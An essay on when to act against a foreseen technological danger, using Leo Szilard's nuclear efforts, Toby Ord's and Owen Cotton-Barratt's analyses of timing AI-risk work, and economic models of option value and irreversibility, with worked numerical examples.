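# When to act against a technological risk, and what difference early action makes

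## What early action is, and how to measure the difference it makes

The Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard tried several times between 1934 and 1945 to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons. He recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968) that he was crossing a London street in September 1933 when he realized that an element that gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. He applied for a patent on the idea in 1934 and later had the British Admiralty keep it secret. Early in 1939 he began asking other physicists not to publish results that might help Germany build a bomb. That August he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. In July 1945, with the bomb almost ready, he circulated a petition against using it on Japanese cities.

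In 1934, Szilard had eleven years before the atomic bomb was used, but he knew of no element that would behave as his idea required. By July 1945, he and his colleagues had settled nearly all the physics, but he knew he could not dissuade the government and hoped only to put the scientists' opposition on record. Anyone who foresees a dangerous technology has to choose when to act while the evidence improves and the chance to change anything shrinks. Szilard's case raises the questions of when it is best to act and how anyone could tell afterwards whether acting made a difference.

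Katja Grace examined the case in *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons*, a 72-page report that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2015. Its purpose was to check whether the familiar story of foresight and success is true, and whether it holds lessons for advanced AI or other disruptive technologies. MIRI's announcement, *New report*, lists five basic conclusions and warns that they "have not been separately vetted". Grace also interviewed Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy at the Stevens Institute of Technology, in April 2014. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, he gives Szilard's patent and the letter to Roosevelt much less weight than popular histories do.

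### Two senses of "early"

An action can be early because the danger is far off or because the evidence for it is poor. People often treat these as the same, since distant dangers tend to be poorly understood. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, a collection of past cases by a group that studies the prospects of AI, distinguishes them. It counts an effort as early action if it begins at least fifteen years before the predicted event, and it lists low concern among well-credentialed scientists as a separate feature.

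Burying nuclear waste is early only in the first sense. The people a leak would harm may not be born for centuries, but physicists have measured the half-life of plutonium-239, about 24,000 years, and engineers can plan around it with some confidence.

In early 1939, war looked close, and Szilard believed that Germany might exploit the recent discovery that uranium atoms could be split. But nobody had yet shown that uranium gives off neutrons when it splits, which a bomb would require. Enrico Fermi, then the leading experimenter in the field, called such neutrons a remote possibility. His Columbia colleague Isidor Rabi asked for a number, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote when you may die of it. Szilard remembered this exchange as the start of a lasting disagreement. Both he and Fermi wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down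 the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

Szilard's 1934 patent was early, or nearly so, in both senses. The fifteen-year test counts back from the date when the actor *expects* the danger, so it depends on a forecast that Szilard never clearly wrote down. AI Impacts thinks it quite plausible that he expected the weapon to be at least fifteen years away, although it came in eleven.

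### Counterfactual value

In his reply, Rabi multiplies the probability of a disaster by what is at stake. This is enough to show that a danger deserves attention, but it leaves out whether action would change the danger. If the chance of disaster stays at ten per cent whatever anyone does, there is no reason to act.

The missing quantity is counterfactual value: the difference between how things go with an action and how they would have gone without it. The future is uncertain, so the calculation has to run over several possible scenarios:

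V = Σ p(s) × [c₀(s) − c₁(s)] × L(s)

Here s is a scenario and p(s) is its probability. The chance of catastrophe in that scenario is c₀(s) if nobody takes the action and c₁(s) if somebody does, so the bracket is the amount by which the action reduces that chance. L(s) is the stake, such as the number of people a catastrophe would kill. The symbol Σ means that the product is summed over all scenarios.

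In an invented example, a physicist can withhold a result that would help a hostile state build a weapon. A catastrophe with that weapon would kill a million people. The physicist considers three scenarios.

| Scenario | Probability | Chance of catastrophe if she publishes | Chance if she withholds | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can build the weapon in time | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
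| The weapon is feasible, but the hostile state lacks money and materials | 30% | 2% | 1% | 3,000 |
| The weapon is feasible and the hostile state has what it needs | 10% | 50% | 30% | 20,000 |

Withholding the result saves an expected 23,000 lives. Almost nine-tenths of that figure comes from a scenario she thinks probably won't happen, and in the most likely scenario withholding it makes no difference.

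The formula's result is only as accurate as the guesses that go into it, and the term in brackets is usually the hardest to guess. That term is negative if the action makes a catastrophe more likely. This simple form assumes the stake is the same with or without the action. It also leaves out the action's own drawbacks, such as slower science or a quarrel with colleagues, which have to be subtracted separately.

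### Judging before and after the fact

An action can be judged *ex ante*, by what the actor could have known at the time, or *ex post*, by what actually happened. The figure of 23,000 lives is ex ante. If it turns out that nobody could have built the weapon in time, withholding the result had an ex post value of zero, but the physicist may still have chosen well.

MIRI's summary of Grace's findings applies both standards to Szilard's efforts. They "probably slowed the German nuclear project in expectation", but may have made little difference because the German programme ended up far behind the American one for unrelated reasons. These claims are consistent because the first is about the expected effect and the second is about the actual effect.

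The ex ante standard is demanding. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord describes someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer and then learns that another risk mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord argues that although she couldn't be expected to know everything, one could blame her for leaving herself exposed to bad luck when she might have waited and known more.

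A successful prediction can also mislead, because the fact that it came true is weak evidence that the person who made it had good grounds. Wellerstein told Grace that he thought no one in 1934 had good reason to believe Szilard's idea would work, and that the patent looks visionary only to someone who ignores its many mistakes.

Judging an action after the fact also takes more than reading the record, which covers only what happened with the action. A historian has to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and two careful historians can reach different conclusions.

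### What an intervention can change

People who want to control a dangerous technology have used four main kinds of intervention, and Szilard tried or proposed all of them. An inventor can own the invention, usually through a patent, and so gain some say over who uses it or reads about it. Researchers can withhold results from publication. Several parties can agree to limit what each will study, build or use. Szilard's memorandum for Roosevelt in the spring of 1945 called for international controls of this sort. Someone who sees the danger can warn a government or help it acquire the technology first.

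These interventions can aim to prevent a technology, so that nobody ever has it, or to delay it. Delay helps only if something useful happens in the meantime, such as a war ending or a defence becoming available. The distinction matters for control of raw materials, for example. By the end of the Second World War, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore. But as Ord writes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), such control could not have lasted, because uranium is so abundant in low-grade ore. It could therefore delay other countries' access to uranium but not prevent it.

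An intervention can also change who has the technology first while making it arrive sooner. AI Impacts contrasts Szilard's effort to keep research results secret, a measure that works mostly by slowing research abroad, with his secret patent, which he arguably meant to speed up research at home.

The formula needs a definition of "catastrophe" before anyone can put numbers to it. Szilard said that he and his colleagues wanted the bomb at first because they feared that the Germans would get ahead, and saw no protection except having bombs of their own. Helping the United States build nuclear weapons lowers the chance of catastrophe if the catastrophe is Germany alone having them, but raises it if the catastrophe is any country having them. By the spring of 1945, with Germany close to defeat, Szilard was questioning the purpose of continuing the work.

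### The physics in brief

The nucleus at the centre of an atom consists of protons, which carry a positive electric charge, and neutrons, which have about the same mass and no charge. A nucleus repels other positively charged particles but not neutrons, which can therefore get inside it, as Wellerstein explains on his blog, Restricted Data.

When a neutron enters a uranium nucleus, the nucleus may split into two large pieces and release energy, a process called fission. Each fission also releases about two and a half neutrons on average. If these split other nuclei, which release more neutrons in turn, the result is a chain reaction. The reaction runs at a steady rate if each fission causes one more, and doubles at each step if each causes two. Ord puts the growth required to get from one nucleus to a useful share of the material at more than twenty powers of ten, which takes about 67 doublings.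 Some neutrons escape through the surface before they hit anything, so the reaction sustains itself only if the piece of material is large enough. The amount needed is called the critical mass.

Slow neutrons are more likely than fast ones to cause fission in uranium. A moderator is a substance that slows neutrons down. The two important moderators in the 1940s were graphite and heavy water, which is water containing a heavier form of hydrogen. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator. A bomb has to use fast neutrons, because in a slow reaction the heat would drive the uranium apart before much of it had split.

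Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form suitable for a bomb. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Bomb-makers can separate out the uranium-235, which is extremely laborious because the two forms are chemically identical. Or they can use a reactor to turn some of the uranium-238 into plutonium, which also works in a bomb and can be extracted chemically because it is a different element.

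### From the neutron to Hiroshima

Szilard's idea came five years before the discovery of fission, nine before the first self-sustaining reaction and twelve before the first use of the bomb, according to the historian Barton Bernstein in *Leo Szilard* (1987). Atomic Archive's *Manhattan Project Chronology* covers the discoveries of the 1930s. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Research Time Line* and OSTI's *Site Map*, the US Department of Energy's index to its history of the American project, cover the later landmarks.

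| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1932 | James Chadwick discovers the neutron | Atomic Archive |
| September 1933 | Szilard conceives of a neutron chain reaction | Szilard |
| March 1934 | Szilard files the first of his patent applications; the Admiralty seals the chain-reaction patent in 1936 | Szilard |
| 1934 | Fermi's team splits uranium without realising it | Ord |
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discover fission in Germany; Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch confirm it | Atomic Archive |
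| 2 February 1939 | Szilard writes to Frédéric Joliot in Paris about withholding results | Szilard |
| 3 March 1939 | Szilard and Walter Zinn detect neutrons from fission in New York | Szilard |
| 18 March and 22 April 1939 | Joliot's team publishes on neutrons from fission | Ord |
| 29 April 1939 | German officials hold a secret meeting on fission; a secret project in the war office follows | Ord |
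| 2 August 1939 | Date of Einstein's letter to Roosevelt | Szilard |
| October 1939 | With war under way in Europe, Roosevelt sets up a committee on uranium | Szilard |
| 1941 | A British committee concludes that a bomb is feasible and reports this to the United States | Grace |
| September 1942 | General Leslie Groves takes charge of the American project, which gets high wartime priority | Ord |
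| 2 December 1942 | Fermi and colleagues achieve the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago | The Christian Science Monitor |
| 16 July 1945 | The United States tests a bomb in the Trinity test | OSTI |
| 6 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima, and three days later Nagasaki | OSTI |

The American effort was very uneven over this period. Ord finds no government commitment before October 1939, a minor one for the next three years, and a major one only from September 1942. The government spent about $15 million on the bomb before then and about $1.8 billion afterward.

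## Reasons to wait and reasons to start

Nearly all the American money for the atomic bomb came after September 1942, when scientists knew roughly what they needed to build, so it paid for things that nobody could have ordered in 1939. But the later work also relied on results that a few physicists had obtained on small budgets while most officials took little interest. Someone who foresees a danger and has limited time or money has to decide how much to use right away and how much to save.

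In a 2014 essay, Ord considers when to work on reducing existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. He compares a unit of labour spent now with the same unit spent years later. An effect he calls nearsightedness makes the later unit more valuable, while course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth can each make the earlier one more valuable.

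### The case for waiting

When a threat is distant, people can misjudge its form and likelihood, and they may not see which measures would help. The AI researcher in Ord's example might have chosen the wrong risk, or done what others would have done anyway. Early research may also address the right risk in the wrong way, or later tools may make the same work easy. Ord thinks it quite plausible that early research is worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

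He guessed this figure rather than calculating it, but reaching it does not require extreme assumptions. Suppose that each of the four possibilities on its own leaves 55 per cent of the value, and that they are independent. Together they leave 0.55⁴, or about 9 per cent. If only two apply, about 30 per cent remains. The case for waiting is therefore much weaker for someone who already knows which danger matters and has good reason to think that nobody else will work on it.

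Nearsightedness is a reason to wait only if the risk will become clearer in time to act, which requires somebody to investigate it. Fermi thought there was a ten per cent chance that fission released neutrons. This became a near certainty because Szilard and Zinn in New York, and Joliot's team in Paris, looked for them.

A planner also needs some idea of how far off the danger is. In 2014 Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate was a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. For the leading researchers among them, the date was 2050. He inferred that most of the risk lay some 25 to 35 years away. In March 2026, Ord's *Broad Timelines* put his own median date for AI that transforms the world at 2038, with an 80 per cent interval from 3 to 100 years. Someone with that forecast cannot tell whether this year is early or late. He warns against waiting for the uncertainty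 to clear, because he expects it to last until the events arrive, when only crude responses will be left.

When to act also depends on who else could do the work. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a short entry in the EA Forum's online topic guide, notes that only people alive now can act on the risks of the next few years, while their successors can deal with later ones. This is a reason to put near threats ahead of distant ones, but not a reason to postpone work on a threat whose date is unknown, since that threat may turn out to be near.

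### The case for starting

Course setting is work that changes the direction of a long effort. Ord's example is a movement that builds up specialists against one risk when it should be building up more broadly useful labour. If a better plan makes each year's work 20% more productive, adopting it thirty years before the danger gains the equivalent of six years' work, compared with one year's work if it is adopted five years before.

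However, a nearsighted planner may choose the new course badly, and the essay does not explain why nearsightedness should do so much damage to research but not to course setting. Part of an answer is that people can sometimes see that a commitment is premature without knowing which commitment is right, in which case the sensible change of course is to commit less.

Self-improvement covers lasting gains in what a person or an organization can do. A degree is worth more at the start of a career than near its end, because the graduate has more years to use it. Ord includes political influence, and anything that makes an organization less likely to collapse, if the gain lasts and needs little upkeep. Political influence may well not meet this condition. His 2026 essay describes how the world could have different people in power, different leading AI companies and different core technologies by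 2035, so an adviser who spends a decade winning the trust of certain officials may find that they have all left.

Growth means using labour now to obtain more labour later. Money that earns a few per cent a year after inflation doubles in two or three decades. Recruiting supporters, some of whom recruit others, can bring faster growth for a while, and Ord thinks an early hour spent this way could very well produce a hundred hours later. Over 25 years, that would require growth of about 20 per cent a year. At 10 per cent, the hour would produce about eleven hours. The gain is smaller if some recruits would have joined anyway. Ord expects growth to level off once the people who are easiest to reach have joined, and he adds that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart.

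Ord gives an example of his own, Giving What We Can, an organization for people who give part of their income to help the very poor. He and William MacAskill launched it in 2009, and he reports that more than 10,000 people had joined after 17 years. This shows that such growth can happen, but it is weak evidence about what a founder should expect, because founders of failed organizations seldom write essays about them.

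Serial depth is the number of steps that people must take one after another. To make a plutonium bomb, for example, people had to build a reactor before they could produce the plutonium, and produce the plutonium before they could build the weapon. If a research problem has six such steps and each takes at least two years, the work takes at least twelve years however many people join in. Work that starts only eight years before the danger arrives will not be finished in time.

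Ord is less certain about serial depth than about his other effects. He thought business examples involved a couple of years at most, and he did not know how to weigh the effect against the chance of working on the wrong problem. The American bomb project gives mixed evidence. Less than three years passed between Groves's appointment and the Trinity test, so even a very hard technical task can go quickly when a government pays for it. But the physics that made the task well defined had taken ten years, from the discovery of the neutron to the first chain reaction.

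### Which work belongs early

Ord concludes that people should build up money, skills, advocates and influence early, because they can use these against whichever danger proves important. Object-level work, which tackles a specific risk directly, should mostly come later, but early enough to complete the steps that must be done in sequence. The best career advice might therefore change over the decades, from building a movement to gathering flexible resources and then to specialist technical work.

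He also thinks it quite plausible that labour spent now on growth, or on finding a better direction, could produce ten times as much value. If this figure and his figure of a tenth are on the same scale, an hour of early movement building is worth a hundred times as much as an hour of early specific research. Both figures are rough guesses, and multiplying them multiplies their errors, so it would be rash to plan around the result.

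Ord makes an exception for some specialist research, which has to come early because it shows whether a risk is credible and which parts of it matter. Early results can also give a subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers, and a movement that stays abstract for too long will have trouble keeping its members. He argues that these cases are consistent with his view, since the research is then valuable because it helps with course setting and growth.

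This defence makes his conclusion hard to refute. Almost any successful early research teaches somebody something or brings somebody into the field, so a defender can always reclassify it afterwards. The distinction is more useful for choosing a project beforehand. Szilard and Zinn's experiment was a good early project by this standard, because physicists would have learned from either result whether to go on worrying. A detailed plan to protect cities against a bomb of unknown design would have been a poor one.

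By 2026 Ord had added a reason for doing direct work now. AI safety and governance are likely to be more neglected today than they will be later, so an extra person makes more difference, and he thinks this sometimes outweighs the danger of finishing too late. Owen Cotton-Barratt had made a similar point in reply to the 2014 essay. Suppose the value of an extra researcher is inversely proportional to the number already at work. If a field has 100 researchers now and will have 1,000 when the danger is close, an extra one now is worth ten times as much, which is enough to cancel a tenfold discount for nearsightedness. But those 1,000 researchers may also repeat or overtake the early researcher's work.

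He still thinks slow projects can be worthwhile. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and that transformative AI has about a one in five chance of arriving in that time, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth. He guesses that a person whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stay with it about half the time.

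The Global Priorities Project also published the 2014 essay. Twelve years later, the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources, featured it again and asked readers whether the past decade's effort had gone to the right things. One commenter replied that the movement still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems, and that good sources of growth had repeatedly lost people and money to other work. A few comments can't settle the question, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the money had been spent differently.

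### Choices that nobody can undo

In the discussion so far, waiting has meant postponing protective work. But for someone deciding whether to release a dangerous technology, waiting is itself a precaution. The hope of better information can therefore be a reason both to spend less on protection today and to hold the technology back.

Economists first worked out the argument for waiting in disputes about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked whether to develop a natural area when later information might show that it was worth preserving. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A government that keeps the forest can still build the road later, but it cannot get the forest back after building the road. Henry proved that planners who replace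 uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they are not averse to risk. The averages leave out the quasi-option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until information arrives that could change it.

In an invented example, a technology has a 0.7 probability of being safe. If it is safe, it yields 10 in each of two periods. If it is harmful, it yields a total of −40, whichever period it is released in. Nobody can withdraw it after release.

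| Choice | Result if safe (70%) | Result if harmful (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20 | −40 | 2 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then release only if safe | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release | 10 | −40 | −5 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A simple cost-benefit test compares releasing the technology now, which is worth 2, with never releasing it, which is worth 0, and so favours release. But if a regulator will learn whether the technology is harmful by waiting, then waiting is worth 7, because she gives up only one period's gain if it is safe and avoids the whole loss if it is harmful. If she would learn nothing by waiting, releasing later is worth −5, which is worse than never releasing, so immediate release is still the best choice.

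Writers define the option value in different ways. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) defines it as the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without learning, here 7 − 0 = 7. Under Traeger's rule, the regulator should go ahead only if the ordinary net benefit, here 2, exceeds the sum of this option value and the value of being able to delay without learning, here 0. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the value of waiting with learning minus the value of the best immediate decision, here 7 − 2 = 5. Under either definition, the regulator should wait.

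The answer depends on the chance of learning and the odds of safety. Suppose the regulator will learn whether the technology is safe before the second period with probability q, and will otherwise keep it off the market. Waiting is then worth 7q, which beats immediate release only if q is above two-sevenths, or about 29 per cent. Now let p be the probability that the technology is safe. Release now is worth 60p − 40 and waiting for certain knowledge is worth 10p, so waiting is better only when p is below 0.8. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) defend this reading of the original theory in *Quasi-Option Value*. They argue that irreversibility reduces the benefits of going ahead, but that the reduced benefits may still exceed the costs.

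Estimates from real cases vary widely. The OECD chapter reports a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, giving up a year's learning amounted to more than 75 per cent of what the average respondent would pay. That survey had only 158 respondents and measured what people said they would pay.

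Calling a choice irreversible can also be imprecise. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, objects that the idea is poorly defined, because time runs one way and any loss is in a sense irreversible. It is more useful to treat irreversibility as a matter of degree. A felled forest, for example, may grow back with different species in it. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* proposes asking how far an effect would fade if people stopped sustaining it, and how far they could reverse it if they tried.

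Waiting can also do lasting damage. The OECD chapter points out that climate policy involves two irreversibilities. A government cannot recover what it spends on cutting emissions, and it may not be able to reverse the warming that occurs while it waits. In the example, the safe technology was still available in the second period, so the regulator lost only one period's gain by waiting. Her 7 would have been smaller if a rival had taken the market by then, or if people had died because they lacked the technology.

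### When waiting teaches nothing

In Arrow and Fisher's model, information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning and contrast it with dependent learning, where only development can supply the information. For example, an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out how much oil lies off a coast, but a biologist can study the medicinal properties of plants in a forest without anyone cutting it down. Fisher and Hanemann think most environmental decisions involve independent learning, but they agree that dependent learning, where it occurs, strengthens the argument for some development.

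How much development to allow at first depends on how much can be learned from a small amount of it. Suppose the regulator can run a trial at a tenth of full scale in the first period. The trial brings a tenth of the usual gains or losses and reveals whether the technology is safe. If it is safe, she gets 1 from the trial and 10 from full release afterwards. If it is harmful, she loses 4 and stops. The expected value is 0.7 × 11 − 0.3 × 4 = 6.5, which is almost as good as learning by waiting and far better than releasing everything at once.

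Many technologies offer no such trial, because their harms appear only in wide use. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*).

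Both halves of the dilemma have the same cause. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a new technology is still changing, and that its effects become evident only as people build it into products, sell them widely and arrange their lives around them. Those arrangements also make the technology hard to change. If city planners had learned in 1900 what cars would do to the air, they could have planned the streets differently, but by 1960 they had suburbs that nobody could reach on foot.

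The regulator would then learn nothing from either the small trial or waiting. By the figures, releasing now is the best option, with a value of 2, but it carries a 30 per cent chance of an irreversible loss of 40.

Collingridge held that people who decide about new technologies act in ignorance and cannot attach probabilities to the outcomes. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem, and he recommended choices that can later be reversed or corrected easily. He traced the inflexibility of mature technologies to entrenched positions, competition, long lead times and large scale, so his remedy amounts to avoiding these where possible. In the example, suppose the regulator releases the technology in a form she can withdraw, any harm becomes apparent by the end of the first period, and withdrawal limits the loss to 10 instead of 40. Immediate release is then worth 0.7 × 20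 − 0.3 × 10 = 11, which is more than she could get even by waiting for certain knowledge. This holds as long as the loss after withdrawal is below about 23.

But flexibility has drawbacks. If the withdrawable version is worth 5 less in total, the 11 falls to 6, and waiting for knowledge would again be better if she could get it that way. A company that designs for easy withdrawal may also lose its market to one that doesn't, and a country may fear losing out to its rivals in the same way.

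To keep a technology correctable, its designers must know roughly what might need correcting, and Collingridge's own premise is that they do not. They can guard against general kinds of trouble, for example by building many small plants instead of one enormous one, but an unexpected kind of harm may get past all these precautions. Some harms also leave no time for correction. A physicist cannot recall a published result, and nobody could have recalled the kind of self-spreading organism that biologists feared when they paused some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s.

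*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* denies that Collingridge described a true dilemma. This view has some merit, because knowledge and control both come in degrees. People can know enough about a danger to take cheap precautions long before they know enough to ban anything, and control that is costly and slow may still be worth having. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling reassess his ideas in light of more recent concerns about accountability and public involvement in innovation. Those concerns matter for his remedy, because a technology that is easy to withdraw may stay in use if the people with the power to withdraw it profit from it.

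### Precaution while the science improves

The prospect of better knowledge is not always a reason to be more careful in the meantime, even when the damage is permanent.

Suppose farmers use a pesticide that builds up in a lake and will permanently ruin it if the total exceeds a limit, which is equally likely to be 1 unit or 3. They will use the pesticide in two periods, and the benefit in each rises with the logarithm of the amount, so each extra bit helps less than the last. If nobody will discover the limit in time, a planner who refuses to risk the lake keeps the total to 1 and allows half a unit in each period. Now suppose scientists will establish the limit before the second period. The planner should then allow about 0.63 units in the first period. She can still keep the total to 1 if that turns out to be the limit, and she has less reason on average to save pesticide for later, because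 the limit may turn out to be 3.

In *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility*, Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich (2000) studied a general version of this problem, in which people consume something now that may cause harm later and expect to know more by then. Better science will let them manage the harm more precisely, which makes present caution less necessary. But they will also use that knowledge to take larger risks when the news is good, which raises the value of having kept their exposure low. In the standard family of preferences the economists examined, the prospect of learning justifies more early restraint only if people's prudence, which measures how strongly they save against uncertainty, is more than twice their aversion to risk. For the most common textbook preferences, this means a coefficient of relative risk aversion below one. Economists often assume a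 value of one or more, in which case the prospect of learning is not by itself a reason for extra restraint. Being unable to undo earlier exposure is a further reason for restraint.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* is more favourable to restraint. It concludes that the prospect of learning reduces irreversible commitments in a wider range of problems than economists had recognized. The result holds if information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility, but fails if people are very reluctant to accept less in one period in return for more in another.

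These models treat the hazard as something people can use in larger or smaller amounts. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a productive but possibly dangerous technology across many sectors while it learns about the risk. They find that adoption should be gradual, usually starting slowly and then speeding up. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why a slow start makes sense. Suppose the technology has a 30 per cent chance of being harmful, and a harmful one has a 20 per cent chance of causing visible trouble in any given year. After five years without trouble, the probability that it is harmful falls to about 12 per cent, and after ten years to about 4 per cent.

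Acemoglu and Lensman find that if the potential damage is large and rises in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster growth calls for slower adoption, because a more productive technology could also do more damage. They also find that firms adopt the technology at the wrong pace when they do not bear all of the damage they might cause.

All of this depends on years without harm being evidence of safety. If a technology causes visible harm only above a certain scale of use, ten harmless years of limited use are weak evidence that it is safe. A regulator who lets adoption speed up because nothing has happened yet may let it pass the dangerous scale just when she is most confident that it is safe.

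### The cost of a false alarm

Restraint usually begins with a warning, and the person who gives it can lose some credibility. Rabi thought a ten per cent chance was high enough to act on, but nine out of ten warnings given at those odds will look mistaken afterwards, and the people who heard them may take the next one less seriously.

The expected value of a warning includes its effect on later warnings. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, B the benefit of the warning if it is, and K the harm to later warnings if it is not. Speaking up is worthwhile if pB is greater than (1 − p)K. If p is ten per cent, B has to be more than nine times K. This condition is easy to meet when the danger is a German atomic bomb, but much harder for someone who issues an alarm every year about something smaller.

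K depends heavily on how people phrase the warning. Suppose listeners think a forecaster is equally likely to be well informed or a crank, and that the events a crank warns of happen only 2 per cent of the time. If she said there was a 20 per cent chance of disaster within five years and nothing happens, they should lower their confidence that she is well informed from 50 per cent to about 45. If she said she was 90 per cent sure, they should lower it to about 9. Stating the odds honestly therefore protects her credibility well, if her listeners remember what she said.

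Ord observes that academics may offer a year as their median estimate, but most people treat it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. Daniel Kokotajlo and others meant their widely read scenario *AI 2027* as an illustration, but many media outlets reported it as a sharp prediction. Ord expects this to hurt people who worry about AI once 2027 has passed. He thinks that if transformative AI takes much longer, those who warned of it may have lost much of their influence by the time it comes. He therefore advises them to be less willing to say things that would discredit them in that case.

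Withholding a warning can also do harm. Ord compares officials who choose whichever forecast suits them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. A volcanologist who withheld that figure to protect her reputation would give the mayor even less reason to prepare. The public also can't always tell whether a warning was a false alarm. If the town reinforces its roofs and a moderate eruption then kills nobody, many residents will conclude that she exaggerated.

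## Models that compare early work with late work

Ord's advice to build a movement first and leave most of the specific research until later suits a danger that is decades away. But nobody knew when human-level AI would arrive, and if it had arrived within ten years, the people who were saving their research for later would have had no chance to do it.

Cotton-Barratt's reply to Ord, *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), addresses this problem. Only people alive now can work on a danger that arrives in a few years, so each of them supplies a larger share of the total effort than they would against a danger in 2060. With diminishing returns, that makes their work on the early danger worth more. He also gave a simpler reason to discount distant dangers: another catastrophe or unforeseen event may ruin the preparations before anyone needs them.

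Cotton-Barratt compares an early scenario, in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015, with a late one, in which it arrives during the 50 years after that. He leaves out the possibility that it takes even longer, because work done today would then matter less. The early scenario favours direct research, for example on how to give an AI the values its makers intend. Researchers might have to assume a particular kind of AI so that they could solve at least some cases in time. The late scenario favours work such as persuading people to take up careers in AI safety, which could take decades to have an effect.

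In 2015, almost everyone thought the late scenario was much more likely than the early one. Cotton-Barratt's models test whether that difference in likelihood is enough to make work on the late scenario more valuable.

### One more unit of work on a problem of unknown difficulty

Suppose nobody knows even roughly how much work a problem needs. It might take 100 researcher-years or 100,000. One way to express this ignorance is to treat every order of magnitude as equally likely, so that the answer is as likely to lie between 100 and 1,000 as between 1,000 and 10,000. If a is the smallest plausible amount and b the largest, the chance that a total effort of x is enough is

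P(x) = (ln x − ln a) / (ln b − ln a)

The chance of success therefore rises with the logarithm of the effort. With these limits, going from 100 researcher-years to 1,000 adds a third to the chance of success. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds another third, but takes ten times as much work. The value of one more unit is the slope of the curve:

P′(x) = 1 / (x × ln(b/a))

So the value of an extra unit of work is proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work done by the deadline, including work not yet started. In this example, one more researcher-year adds about a 1 in 7,000 chance of solving the problem if the total is 1,000 researcher-years, and about 1 in 70,000 if the total is 10,000. The range of possible difficulties matters much less. For the same x, an extra unit is worth half as much if the range spans six orders of magnitude instead of three.

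Cotton-Barratt uses this result to compare a unit of work for the early scenario, S, with a unit for the late one, L:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here v is the value of the extra unit, p is the probability of the scenario, n is the relevance of today's work, allowing for nearsightedness, and r is the total effort each problem will receive by its deadline. The ratio for r is inverted because a unit is worth less where there is more other work.

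He asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group where he worked, for their estimates. By their median answers, the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the late one, today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario as to the late one, and the problem would receive ten times as much total effort in the late scenario. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much as one on the late scenario.

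### When work attracts more work

The calculation above assumes that work done today does not affect how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt did not believe this, so he also built a model in which the work on each problem grows exponentially, in proportion to the work already done.

Let h be the past work on a problem. After t years of growth at rate g the total is h × e^(gt). One extra unit today raises the total at every later date by the same proportion, 1/h. If people have put in 200 researcher-years so far, for example, two more make all the later totals 1 per cent larger. And when the chance of success rises with the logarithm of effort, making the total 1 per cent larger adds the same amount to that chance whether the deadline is in ten years or in fifty. The date drops out, and the comparison becomes

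v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

By the median estimate, people had done three times as much work on the late scenario as on the early one. A unit of work on the early scenario was therefore worth 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as much as a unit on the late scenario, which made late work about one and a half times as valuable per unit.

The two models give different answers because they treat future researchers differently. The direct-value model assumes that plenty of people will work on the late problem whatever anyone does today, so an extra person should work on the early one, which will have fewer. In the growth model, an extra person today helps bring in those later researchers. This removes the factor of ten for future effort and the 1.5 for relevance, so the early scenario's only remaining advantage is that people have neglected it so far.

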